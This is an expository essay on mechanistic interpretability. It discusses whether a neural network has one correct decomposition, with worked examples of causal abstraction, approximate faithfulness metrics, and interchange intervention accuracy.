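# Approximate faithfulness and whether a neural network has one best decomposition

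## The claim that a network has one correct decomposition

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters, and nobody designs the procedure that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which intermediate quantities a trained network computes and how it gets from them to an output. Researchers usually begin by dividing the network into parts and explaining what each part does. They divide the same network in many ways, and they disagree about whether one of these divisions is the right one. The disagreement is partly philosophical, but it is also practical, because the proposed divisions fit large networks only approximately.

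### Weights, activations and parts

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. Once training has ended they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output. In a simple layered network, layer $l$ turns the activations of the layer below into new ones:

$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

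Here $W_l$ and $b_l$ hold the weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h_l$ is the activation of one neuron.

A decomposition divides a network's activations or weights into parts and describes what each part does. For activations, the usual form is a sum, $h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where the $d_i$ are fixed directions and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is present on input $x$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of many such directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Weights are harder to divide because a network's parameters form a single long vector with no obvious parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that searches for components that add up to this vector, chosen so that any one input requires as few of them as possible.

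*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews why neurons are unsatisfactory as the parts of a network, though they might seem the natural choice. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. So do attention heads, which move information between words in a language model. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. Researchers therefore look for parts that the architecture does not define, and the review describes the aim as carving a network "at its joints". Researchers have not agreed on one kind of part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called "features" (neurons, directions, dictionary elements and nodes in a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

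### One small network, two readings

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. In one network they found a subnetwork that computes XOR by itself, and they tried to describe each of its neurons as a logic gate. To do this, they picked a cut-off for the neuron, counted activations above it as 1 and below it as 0, and checked which gate gives those outputs.

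Two cut-offs work for P, a neuron in the first layer. A cut-off of −0.003 makes P a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and a cut-off of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both work because P's activation must fall into three bands: high when both inputs are 0, intermediate when only one is 1, and low when both are 1. The neighbouring neuron, Q, has the same three bands, so it can also be read as either gate.

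On reading A, P is NAND, Q is NOR, and a later neuron computes "P implies Q". On reading B, P is NOR, Q is NAND, and the later neuron computes "Q implies P". On both readings, the output negates the later neuron's result.

| Run | Reading A: P, Q, output | Reading B: P, Q, output |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| One input 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Both inputs 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
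| Both inputs 0, with P set to its activation for "both inputs 1" | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

In the first three rows, both readings give the correct output and fit the activations of P and Q, so just watching the subnetwork run can't distinguish them. The last row describes an interchange intervention, in which the experimenter forces P, partway through a run, to the activation it had on another input and lets everything downstream compute as usual. The output stays at 0 under reading A and flips to 1 under reading B. Whichever happens, one reading is wrong about how the subnetwork works, although both are right about what it does on ordinary inputs.

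A monist could go further and doubt both readings. P has three bands, so "P shows how many inputs are 1" may describe it better than either gate does, and NAND and NOR may conflict only because both require binary labels.

The difference between observing and intervening matters in large models too, because finding a direction in the activations does not by itself establish how the network uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three tests from Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations represents some property. One needs only observation and is met if a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can recover the property. The other two need interventions. Removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and patching it in from another run must make the model more likely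 to treat the input as having the property when it does not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts such claims into six levels. The lowest is that the activations statistically encode a feature. The highest, mechanistic faithfulness, requires an account to predict the results, both inside the network and in its behaviour, of hypothetical changes that the account was not fitted to.

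### Conflict and mere difference

Two decompositions can differ and still be compatible, and the debate over whether a network has one correct decomposition concerns only incompatible ones. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify in the same way but use different computational abstractions. A computational abstraction is a pair $(S, \tau)$, where $S$ is the subnetwork that produces the behaviour and the alignment map $\tau$ matches activations of $S$ to values of the variables in the explanatory algorithm.

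Explanations of the same behaviour can conflict by proposing different algorithms or by putting the same algorithm in different places. Readings A and B conflict in the second way. Both amount to the formula "not (NAND implies NOR)", but they assign its gates to different neurons. The 24 readings that the researchers list for this subnetwork also include pairs with different formulas. In one such pair, each hidden neuron's gate and cut-off are the same in both readings, but the output depends on one neuron in the layer below in one reading and on two in the other.

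Under this definition, explanations do not conflict if they cover different behaviours or different levels of abstraction. One account of a rectangle detector might list edge detectors, right-angle detectors and a final AND gate, while another gives the arithmetic inside each detector, and both can be true. Explanations that differ only in their labels do not conflict either. Méloux and colleagues ignore swaps of 0 and 1 when they count readings, and the equivalent for a dictionary of directions is to ignore changes to the directions' numbering, sign or scale.

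The clause about place is open to an objection. A network might hold two copies of an intermediate result, in which case two explanations that place it in different locations are both true, unless each is meant to give the only location. Méloux and colleagues count such a pair as incompatible because the two explanations trace different causal pathways from input to output. Whether that is fair depends on whether researchers meant their original explanations to rule out others, which they rarely state.

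### The argument for monism

Monism is the view that a network's own computation makes exactly one decomposition correct, apart from trivial relabelling. Pluralism is the view that several incompatible decompositions of one network can be equally correct. The case for monism seldom appears in full, but it runs like this:

1. A trained network performs a definite computation.
2. A decomposition is correct if, and only if, it matches that computation.
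3. Only one decomposition matches it, relabelling aside.
4. So exactly one decomposition is correct, whatever anyone wants it for.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to defending them all. They hold that a trained network contains exactly one "ur-explanation", the idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation layer by layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs.

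Nobody doubts that a network's computation is definite at the level of arithmetic. One can write out every multiplication for a given input, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that this "straightforward explanation" amounts to a proof of the output but usually explains very little. Monism requires the computation to be definite at the level of learned variables too. To argue that it is, they adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that neural networks predict unseen data very well, so their internal variables probably correspond to something real. They then apply the same argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass the tests for representation under intervention,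 it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were very different from the ur-explanation.

The no-miracles argument is a decent reason to think that there is structure to find, but a much weaker reason to think that only one decomposition matches it. If two incompatible explanations predicted equally well, the argument would support both equally. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions. A pluralist can therefore accept that the network performs a definite computation and dispute only that it has one correct decomposition.

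### Who leans which way

Outside that paper, monism appears mostly in how researchers phrase their aims. The review by Sharkey and colleagues suggests it by referring to joints and asking how to "correctly decompose networks into atomic units", though the review synthesizes many people's views and carries a disclaimer that it need not reflect any individual author's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* aims to decompose a network into the mechanisms that the network itself uses. Méloux and colleagues cite phrases such as "discover the circuit" from well-known papers as signs that researchers assume uniqueness. A definite article is weak evidence of a philosophical position, and Méloux and colleagues know of no work on circuits that states the assumption openly.

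Some researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a network's one correct decomposition, without denying that it exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as a unique and complete list of atomic features, and argue that SAEs do not find one. They suggest either looking for such units by other means or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Monists can accept the first suggestion and pluralists the second. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that SAEs may fail to reflect the model's own internal structure, which presupposes that the model has one.

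Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend pluralism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that biological mechanisms contain further mechanisms, that no level is uniquely the mechanistic one, and that the same should hold for networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also treats approaches at different scales as compatible, and calls SAE features underdetermined because they do not form a unique decomposition. But accounts at different levels do not conflict under the definition above, so a monist can accept the point about levels and still claim that each level has one correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues disagree with the monist more sharply when they propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror the network's "real"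 structure. This proposal rejects the premise that being correct means matching the computation.

Méloux and colleagues do not take a side. They think that having several valid explanations may be harmless if the goal is only prediction and control, but that finding a single explanation will require stricter criteria than the field now uses.

### From a match to the best match

In practice, matching is a matter of degree, but the argument for monism treats it as yes-or-no. Sharkey and colleagues list excessive reconstruction error among the main faults of sparse dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that substituting some published explanations for the computation they describe noticeably changes a model's performance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, so researchers also lack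 a shared standard for a perfect match.

If no available decomposition matches exactly, then on a strict reading of the argument none of them is correct. A monist may answer that the correct one is still undiscovered. That may be true, but it doesn't help researchers choose among the decompositions they have. The other response is to treat correctness as a matter of degree, which fits the phrase "to the extent that" in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. A decomposition is then correct to the degree that it matches the network's computation, and the monist's preferred decomposition is the one that matches best.

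The new version of the claim assumes more than the old one. It assumes that any two rival decompositions can be compared and that one ranks above all the others. It also has to exclude the full arithmetic trace, which matches the network perfectly and would otherwise always rank first. So the comparison has to be limited to decompositions that simplify the network to a similar degree. Méloux and colleagues hold something similar fixed when they define incompatibility.

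Ranking decompositions by faithfulness can have three outcomes. One decomposition may be more faithful than every incompatible rival. Two incompatible decompositions may tie for most faithful. Or there may be no common ranking. For example, one decomposition may predict the results of interventions better while another leaves less of the activations unexplained, and nothing about the network may settle how to weigh one virtue against the other. These two decompositions are not tied, because a slight improvement to either would break a tie but could leave them as hard to rank as before.

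If one decomposition were more faithful than all the others, that would support monism, though a narrow lead over imperfect rivals would support it less than being the only decomposition that matches the network. Whether monism can allow for any error is a separate question. A tie for most faithful would favour pluralism unless a finer measure broke it. If the decompositions have no common ranking, "best" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this last point. Extending a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob, they say that one can interpret a network only at a given precision and with a given metric for precision, and they accept that the choice of metric depends on the interpreter's values.

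## How causal abstraction becomes a matter of degree

Causal abstraction defines mathematically when a simple explanation matches a network's computation. The basic definition is all-or-nothing, like the monist's original argument. Researchers have extended it to imperfect matches by measuring the mismatch, but they must first choose how to measure it.

### The exact version

The theory compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A network already has this form, with neurons as the variables and the layer equations as the rules. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as the low-level model and the proposed explanation as the high-level model.

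A task about two pairs of shapes illustrates the theory. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one matches. The high-level model is an algorithm with two intermediate variables. $Y_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $Y_2$ whether the second does, and the output is True when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal. The low-level model is a small network with hand-set weights.

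An alignment connects the two. It assigns four neurons in the first hidden layer to $Y_1$ and four others in that layer to $Y_2$, and leaves the later hidden neurons unassigned. For each group, it supplies a function that maps the group's activations to a value of the variable. Together these functions form the alignment map $\tau$ and determine $\omega$, which translates interventions on the neurons into interventions on the variables. For example, forcing the four neurons assigned to $Y_1$ to activations that stand for "False" translates to setting $Y_1$ to False.

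The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the translated intervention, and Solve gives the final values of all the variables. The equation requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result (left side) gives the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm (right side).

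Suppose the input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. An interchange intervention now gives the $Y_1$ neurons the activations they have on an input that starts with a square and a triangle. In the algorithm, $Y_1$ becomes False and $Y_2$ is still False, so the output changes to True. The network's output must change to True as well. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to combine one input with a replacement for $Y_1$ from a second and a replacement for $Y_2$ from a third. Exact abstraction requires the equation to hold for all of these and for the simpler interventions, and the researchers' code confirms that it does.

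Even an exact match holds only for a particular set of interventions. In this example, $\omega$ covers only activations that some input produces, because no others have a translation. The equation also does not require a separate test of the unassigned neurons. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly let the modeller decide which variables are relevant, and recommends intervening on the excluded variables to check that they do not influence the proposed computation.

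### Four choices

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science generally match the underlying system only approximately. Their running example is a simple model that predicts sea surface temperatures in the Pacific from wind patterns. Its predictions are informative but somewhat inaccurate, so an all-or-nothing definition of abstraction would not distinguish it from a useless model.

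Geiger and colleagues therefore replace the equation with a number:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]$$

The two routes are the same as before, but they no longer have to agree. The formula has three new ingredients, and a fourth is optional:

- Sim compares the two resulting states of the high-level model and returns a number, which may be a similarity or a distance.
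- $\mathbb{P}$ is a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic, such as the mean, that turns the many comparisons into one number.
- $\eta$ is a cut-off for calling the high-level model an approximate abstraction at all.

The paper requires an approximate abstraction to have a Sim value above $\eta$, which makes sense if Sim is a similarity score. If Sim is a distance, the value must be below $\eta$ instead.

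The investigator chooses all four, and usually the alignment too, so the result describes a network and an explanation under one alignment and one way of scoring. One way of scoring is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes as a graded faithfulness metric. In IIA, Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the mean.

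### Two ways of adding

Geiger and colleagues work through the definition with two models of addition. The low-level model, here called the exact adder, adds any two whole numbers. The high-level model, the tens adder, works only with multiples of ten. The alignment map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. The paper uses a percent sign for this operation, which in programming normally gives the remainder after division. But remainders after division by ten run from 0 to 9, and the tens adder has none of these values except 0, so the sign must mean rounding down here.

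For 17 + 25, the exact adder gives 42, which rounds down to 40. The tens adder starts from 10 and 20 and gives 30, so the error is 10. For 12 + 25, the rounded exact sum and the tens adder's output are both 30. The two values differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, because the exact adder then carries a ten and the tens adder doesn't receive the digits that produce it.

In the paper, Sim is the absolute difference between the two sums, $\mathbb{P}$ is uniform over pairs of addends and $\mathbb{S}$ is the mean. No uniform distribution over all whole numbers exists, but only the last digits affect the error, so only they need to be uniform and independent. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry. The error is 10 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, so the mean error is $0.45 \times 10 = 4.5$.

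With the same interventions, the worst error is 10 and the two routes agree exactly in 55% of cases. These are three degrees of faithfulness for one pair of models under one alignment. Changing $\mathbb{P}$ gives still others:

| Last digits, drawn uniformly | Mean error | Worst error | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 4.5 | 10 | 55% |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 to 9 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

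The tens adder is an exact abstraction for numbers ending in 0 to 4, so someone who happened to test only those numbers would conclude that it is exact.

The choice of Sim also affects the error. The paper compares only the sums, but the high-level state also includes the two addends, on which the routes always agree. Averaging the error over all three variables would reduce it from 4.5 to 1.5. Dividing the error by the true sum would make it negligible for addends in the millions. If $\eta$ limited the mean error to 5, the tens adder would count as an approximate abstraction, but with a limit of 4 it would not. All of these figures are correct, and learning more about the two adders would not change them.

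### The worst case and the average

Beckers and colleagues start with the worst-case error. For each allowed intervention and each setting of the external conditions, they measure the distance between the translated low-level result and the high-level prediction. The largest distance is the abstraction's error. They match low-level conditions to high-level ones in whatever way makes this error smallest. They prove that the error is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

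The maximum error guarantees that the prediction will be off by no more than that amount under any allowed intervention. This is valuable if a single bad failure would be very harmful, and Geiger and colleagues say that safety may call for a perfectly faithful interpretation on some kinds of input. But the maximum ignores how often errors occur. For example, the tens adder is wrong in 45% of cases and a rival that always adds an extra ten is wrong in 55%, but both have a maximum error of 10.

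Beckers and colleagues also object to the maximum because it counts rare low-level cases, which an abstraction is often meant to leave out. For example, one could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. People don't mean this when they talk about setting the temperature, and a model of the room shouldn't fail because it mispredicts what would happen next. They therefore define versions of the error that average over external conditions and over the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighting each way by its probability. These versions still take the maximum over high-level interventions. Another version measures the probability that the error reaches some threshold. For the tens adder with uniform last digits, that probability is 45% for any threshold up to 10 and zero above it.

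*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) defines the overall error as the largest error over interventions, while other work cited by *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses the expected error. One practical advantage of the expected error is that researchers can estimate it from a sample of interventions. A sample can't give an upper bound on the largest error, because an intervention outside the sample may produce a larger one. This is a good reason to report the expected error for a large network, but it doesn't help decide which measure better captures faithfulness.

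*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation of a circuit $\eta$-faithful if its outputs are within $\eta$ of the circuit's outputs across the inputs of a task. This definition does not require a distance between internal variables, which may be symbols with no natural scale. However, the error bound does not show how far off the internal variables are.

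### Errors in a chain of simplifications

Researchers often simplify in stages, for instance from a network to a subnetwork and from there to an algorithm. If every stage is exact, the whole chain is exact too. Under some common measures of error, however, small errors at each stage can produce a large error overall.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the error from two successive simplifications can exceed the sum of their separate errors. Their example is a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify it in two steps, deleting the influence of one air conditioner and then the other. They quantify error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. With both air conditioners forced to their top setting,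 the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, a total of 0.61, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The original predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, while the final model very rarely does. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that, however small the error allowed at each step, two steps can produce an arbitrarily large overall error.

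Rischel and Weichwald propose a measure that avoids this. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two models generates an outcome. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much information the outcome gives about the coin flip. Its square root is a distance that runs from 0, when the models make identical predictions, to 1, when their predictions never overlap. Rischel and Weichwald average over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, compute this distance, and take the largest value over all high-level interventions as the error. They prove that the error of two successive simplifications is at most the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the separate errors are 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

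This is only an upper bound, and it weakens as the chain gets longer. After ten stages with an error of 0.1 each, the bound is 1, which is the maximum possible error.

Beckers and colleagues find that the order of the stages also affects the error bound. If an exact abstraction comes first and an approximation with error $\alpha$ follows, the overall error is at most $\alpha$. If the low-level model is approximated first and then abstracted exactly, the bound is $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the alignment map stretches the distance between the two low-level results. Rounding can stretch distances a lot. For example, 19 and 20 differ by 1, but after rounding down to tens they differ by 10. Any alignment map that applies a cut-off to activations has the same weakness, because a tiny error near the cut-off can turn a 0 into a 1.

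### What the choice of metric concedes

Geiger and colleagues write that faithfulness comes in degrees, but that "precisely which metric of faithfulness is correct will depend on the situation". Beckers and colleagues likewise call the choice of distance "application-dependent". They imagine a model whose variables include a person's gender and height. One researcher doesn't care about gender and gives errors in it zero weight, while another cares about gender but gives zero weight to height.

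This partly supports the pluralist, as did Ayonrinde and Jaburi's concession that the choice of metric depends on the interpreter's values. Here the choice of Sim, $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{S}$ depends on those values, and better data would not remove that dependence. In climate science, one might attribute some of it to ignorance of the underlying system, but Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable of a neural network with perfect precision.

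The monist can fairly reply, as far as $\mathbb{P}$ is concerned, that two investigators who test different interventions are asking about different parts of a network's behaviour, and that one decomposition could still be right about all of them. If one thermometer is more accurate below freezing and another above it, which is better depends on the range of temperatures someone wants to measure, but it doesn't follow that there are two correct temperatures.

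The monist can add that the choices stop mattering when the match is perfect. A proper distance is zero only between identical states, so if Sim is a proper distance on full states and $\mathbb{P}$ gives every intervention some probability, the mean error and the worst error are each zero if and only if the abstraction is exact. On this view, the metric grades imperfect explanations but plays no part in what makes an explanation correct. I find no answer to this argument in either paper, since neither discusses monism, but the argument helps the monist less than it seems to.

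An exact match need not be unique. Geiger and colleagues prove that any invertible redescription of a network's state is an exact match. In one of their examples, a small network computes whether two binary inputs are both 1, and its hidden layer stores the inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. One can describe the hidden layer in the tilted coordinates, where each variable mixes the two inputs, or in straightened ones, where each variable holds one input. Both descriptions have zero error, so they are equally faithful, but most people would prefer the straightened one because it is simpler.

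Sim is harder for the monist to explain away than $\mathbb{P}$, because a weight on one kind of error doesn't pick out a part of the network's behaviour. Rischel and Weichwald object to having to choose a distance between outcomes at all. They argue that this choice requires investigators to decide how important the high-level variables are when they have only just invented them. It also requires knowing what the model is for, and anyone who knows that could simply test the model on the task. Their own measure needs only the probabilities of the outcomes. The requirement that errors add up sensibly along a chain also doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and it counts against the KL divergence.

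That narrows the options but still leaves more than one. Rischel and Weichwald present the Jensen–Shannon distance as only one example of a suitable measure, and it ignores the size of an error. Suppose the tens adder receives 10 and 20, which stand for any numbers from 10 to 19 and from 20 to 29, all equally likely. It always predicts 30, whereas the exact adder's rounded result is 30 in 55% of cases and 40 in the rest. The Jensen–Shannon distance between these predictions is about 0.52. It would still be 0.52 if the exact adder's other result were 4,000 instead of 40, because the distance depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on how far apart they are. Someone has to choose whether the size of an error should count, since neither adder determines the answer.

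## What an interchange intervention accuracy below one can mean

Tests of causal abstraction in trained networks usually end in a single number, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output, so it takes no account of the size of an error. For one variable $V$ of an algorithm $H$, aligned with a group of neurons $N$ in a network $L$, the formula is:

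$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\Big[H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = \tau\big(L_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base input that both models run on, and $s$ is the source input that supplies the new value. $V(s)$ is the variable's value on the source, $N(s)$ is the neurons' activations on it, and $\tau$ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms. The bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds, meaning the intervention passes, and 0 otherwise. When there are too many input pairs to run them all, researchers run a sample, which adds sampling error.

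An IIA of 1 means that every swap came out as predicted. A lower value is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on why the other swaps failed. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of interventions is mostly right or could be completely misleading.

### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

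Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND. The algorithm copies the first input into $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, and outputs True if both are True. The network encodes True as 1 and False as 0, and computes:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

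The network outputs True if $o$ is positive. It is right on all four input combinations, since $o$ is 0.05 when both inputs are True and at most −0.45 otherwise. The alignment pairs $h_1$ with $V_1$ and $h_2$ with $V_2$.

Now let the base be (False, True) and the source (True, False), and swap the first variable. In the algorithm, $V_1$ becomes True and $V_2$ is already True, so the output changes to True. In the network, $h_1$ rises from 0.05 to 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.5. This makes $o$ −0.05, so the output stays False and the intervention fails.

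Four bases, four sources and two variables make 32 interventions. The algorithm outputs True in only eight of them, four for each variable. These are the four for $V_1$:

| Base | Source | Network's $o$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | True, True | 0.05 | pass |
| False, True | True, True | 0 | fail |
| True, True | True, False | 0 | fail |
| False, True | True, False | −0.05 | fail |

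The four interventions on $V_2$ that should give True produce the same sums, so they add three more failures. The network passes all 24 interventions that should give False. It therefore passes 26 of 32, the 81.25% that the paper reports. In four of the six failures $o$ is exactly 0, so the score also depends on the convention that the network outputs False at 0. If it output True there, its IIA would be 93.75%.

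A score of 81.25% is only slightly better than a trivial network would get. A network that always output False would pass 24 of the 32 interventions, or 75%, and so would one that gave the right answer for the base and ignored the swap. Only eight of the 32 swaps should change the output, and the real network gets four of those right. We can't tell whether an IIA is high or low without a baseline of this kind, and the baseline differs between algorithms because it depends on how often the algorithm predicts each output.

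### Searching for the variable

In a larger network, researchers don't know in advance where a variable might be. Early methods tried groups of neurons one after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the weakness of this approach using the small network whose hidden layer stores its two inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, True), and the experimenter swaps the first hidden neuron. The output should change to True, but it doesn't. Two of the 32 interventions fail, which gives an IIA of 93.75%. If the experimenter first rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees and then swaps a coordinate, all 32 succeed.

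Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. It runs the network on the base and the source, rotates both sets of activations, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and lets the rest of the network run:

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R\,h(s) + (I - M)\,R\,h(b)\big)$$

$R$ is the rotation, and $M$ selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. The algorithm supplies the output the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make that output more likely, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher chooses the number of coordinates, but a later version, Boundless DAS, learns it along with the rotation.

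DAS can find alignments with much higher IIA than alignments with groups of neurons. In a network trained on the earlier task of comparing two pairs, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities first. The best alignment with groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%.

But a method that optimises a score can raise it by exploiting accidents. On a network with random weights, DAS could not raise IIA above the 50% chance level when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found alignments with IIA of up to 69% in a randomly initialised language model with 7 billion parameters, where always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. The alignments' IIA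 fell to 0% when the researchers changed the instructions or inputs. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses another control, training a second intervention on the same pairs of sentences with the labels flipped. If the flipped version works as well as the real one, the real one shows only that the labels are separable. All of these searches allow only rotations, and the risk of exploiting accidents is greater if the alignment map can take any form.

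### Failures of the search

Accuracy is sometimes below one because the algorithm has been aligned with the wrong part of the network. For the equality network, the same algorithm scored 100% in the first hidden layer, 57% in the second and 50% in the third, with the same number of neurons and intervention size. When location is the problem, the score depends heavily on the layer, the token position or the number of coordinates, and is high for some choice of these. This kind of shortfall doesn't count against monism, since the algorithm was right and only the alignment was wrong.

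A search by gradient descent can also settle on a rotation that no small change improves, although a better one exists. If that happens, runs from different random starting points should give different scores, and longer training may help. Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best result, reasoning that the best attainable alignment is what matters.

Very low scores are hard to diagnose. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a Boundless DAS search for the carry in column addition in two checkpoints of a language model. The researchers compared three runs at the selected location. The interventions they chose produced the exact predicted answer on 1.6% of new problems for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other. Scores on the problems used to choose the intervention were about as low, at 3.1% and 9.4%,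 so overfitting can't be the main explanation. The models may not use a carry variable at that point or may store it in a form that no rotation isolates, or all three runs may have failed.

Wu and colleagues accept that failing to find a structure does not prove it absent, because their method could miss a variable that the network encodes in a highly non-linear way. A monist can therefore still hold that the network has one best decomposition after any number of failed searches. But those failures don't support the monist's view, and appealing to undiscovered alignments becomes less convincing as searches get more thorough.

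### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

An algorithm may describe what the network does on some inputs but not on others. Pîslar and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, a task with 1,000 possible inputs. They wrote several small algorithms, each with a single intermediate variable: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. They used DAS to look for each variable in each layer.

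They could locate each of the three numbers up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, no algorithm with an informative intermediate variable fitted perfectly, though "first number plus second number" did better than the other partial sums. They concluded that a given middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

Their remedy is to combine algorithms. For each candidate algorithm, they build a graph with one node per input. The link between two inputs has weight 1 if swapping the variable works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. A greedy procedure then removes the largest group of inputs it can find on which some candidate reaches a chosen IIA, and repeats on the rest. Any leftover inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step and makes no claim about how the network computes it.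 The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". When IIA had to be 100%, no single candidate covered more than half of the inputs at layer 10. One combination of candidates covered 75%. In that combination, the network stored the operator that applies to X for some inputs and the result of applying it for others. Another combination covered 88%.

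These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because the procedure tests swaps only between inputs in the same group. If no group holds more than half of the inputs, a combination that covers 75% of them accounts for at most 31% of all ordered pairs ($0.5^2 + 0.25^2$). The researchers also trained the alignments on 4,096 examples, which is the number of ordered pairs of 64 inputs, and chose the groups based on which swaps worked. When they lowered the required IIA to 80%, every candidate covered every input, so the score could not distinguish the hypotheses at that threshold.

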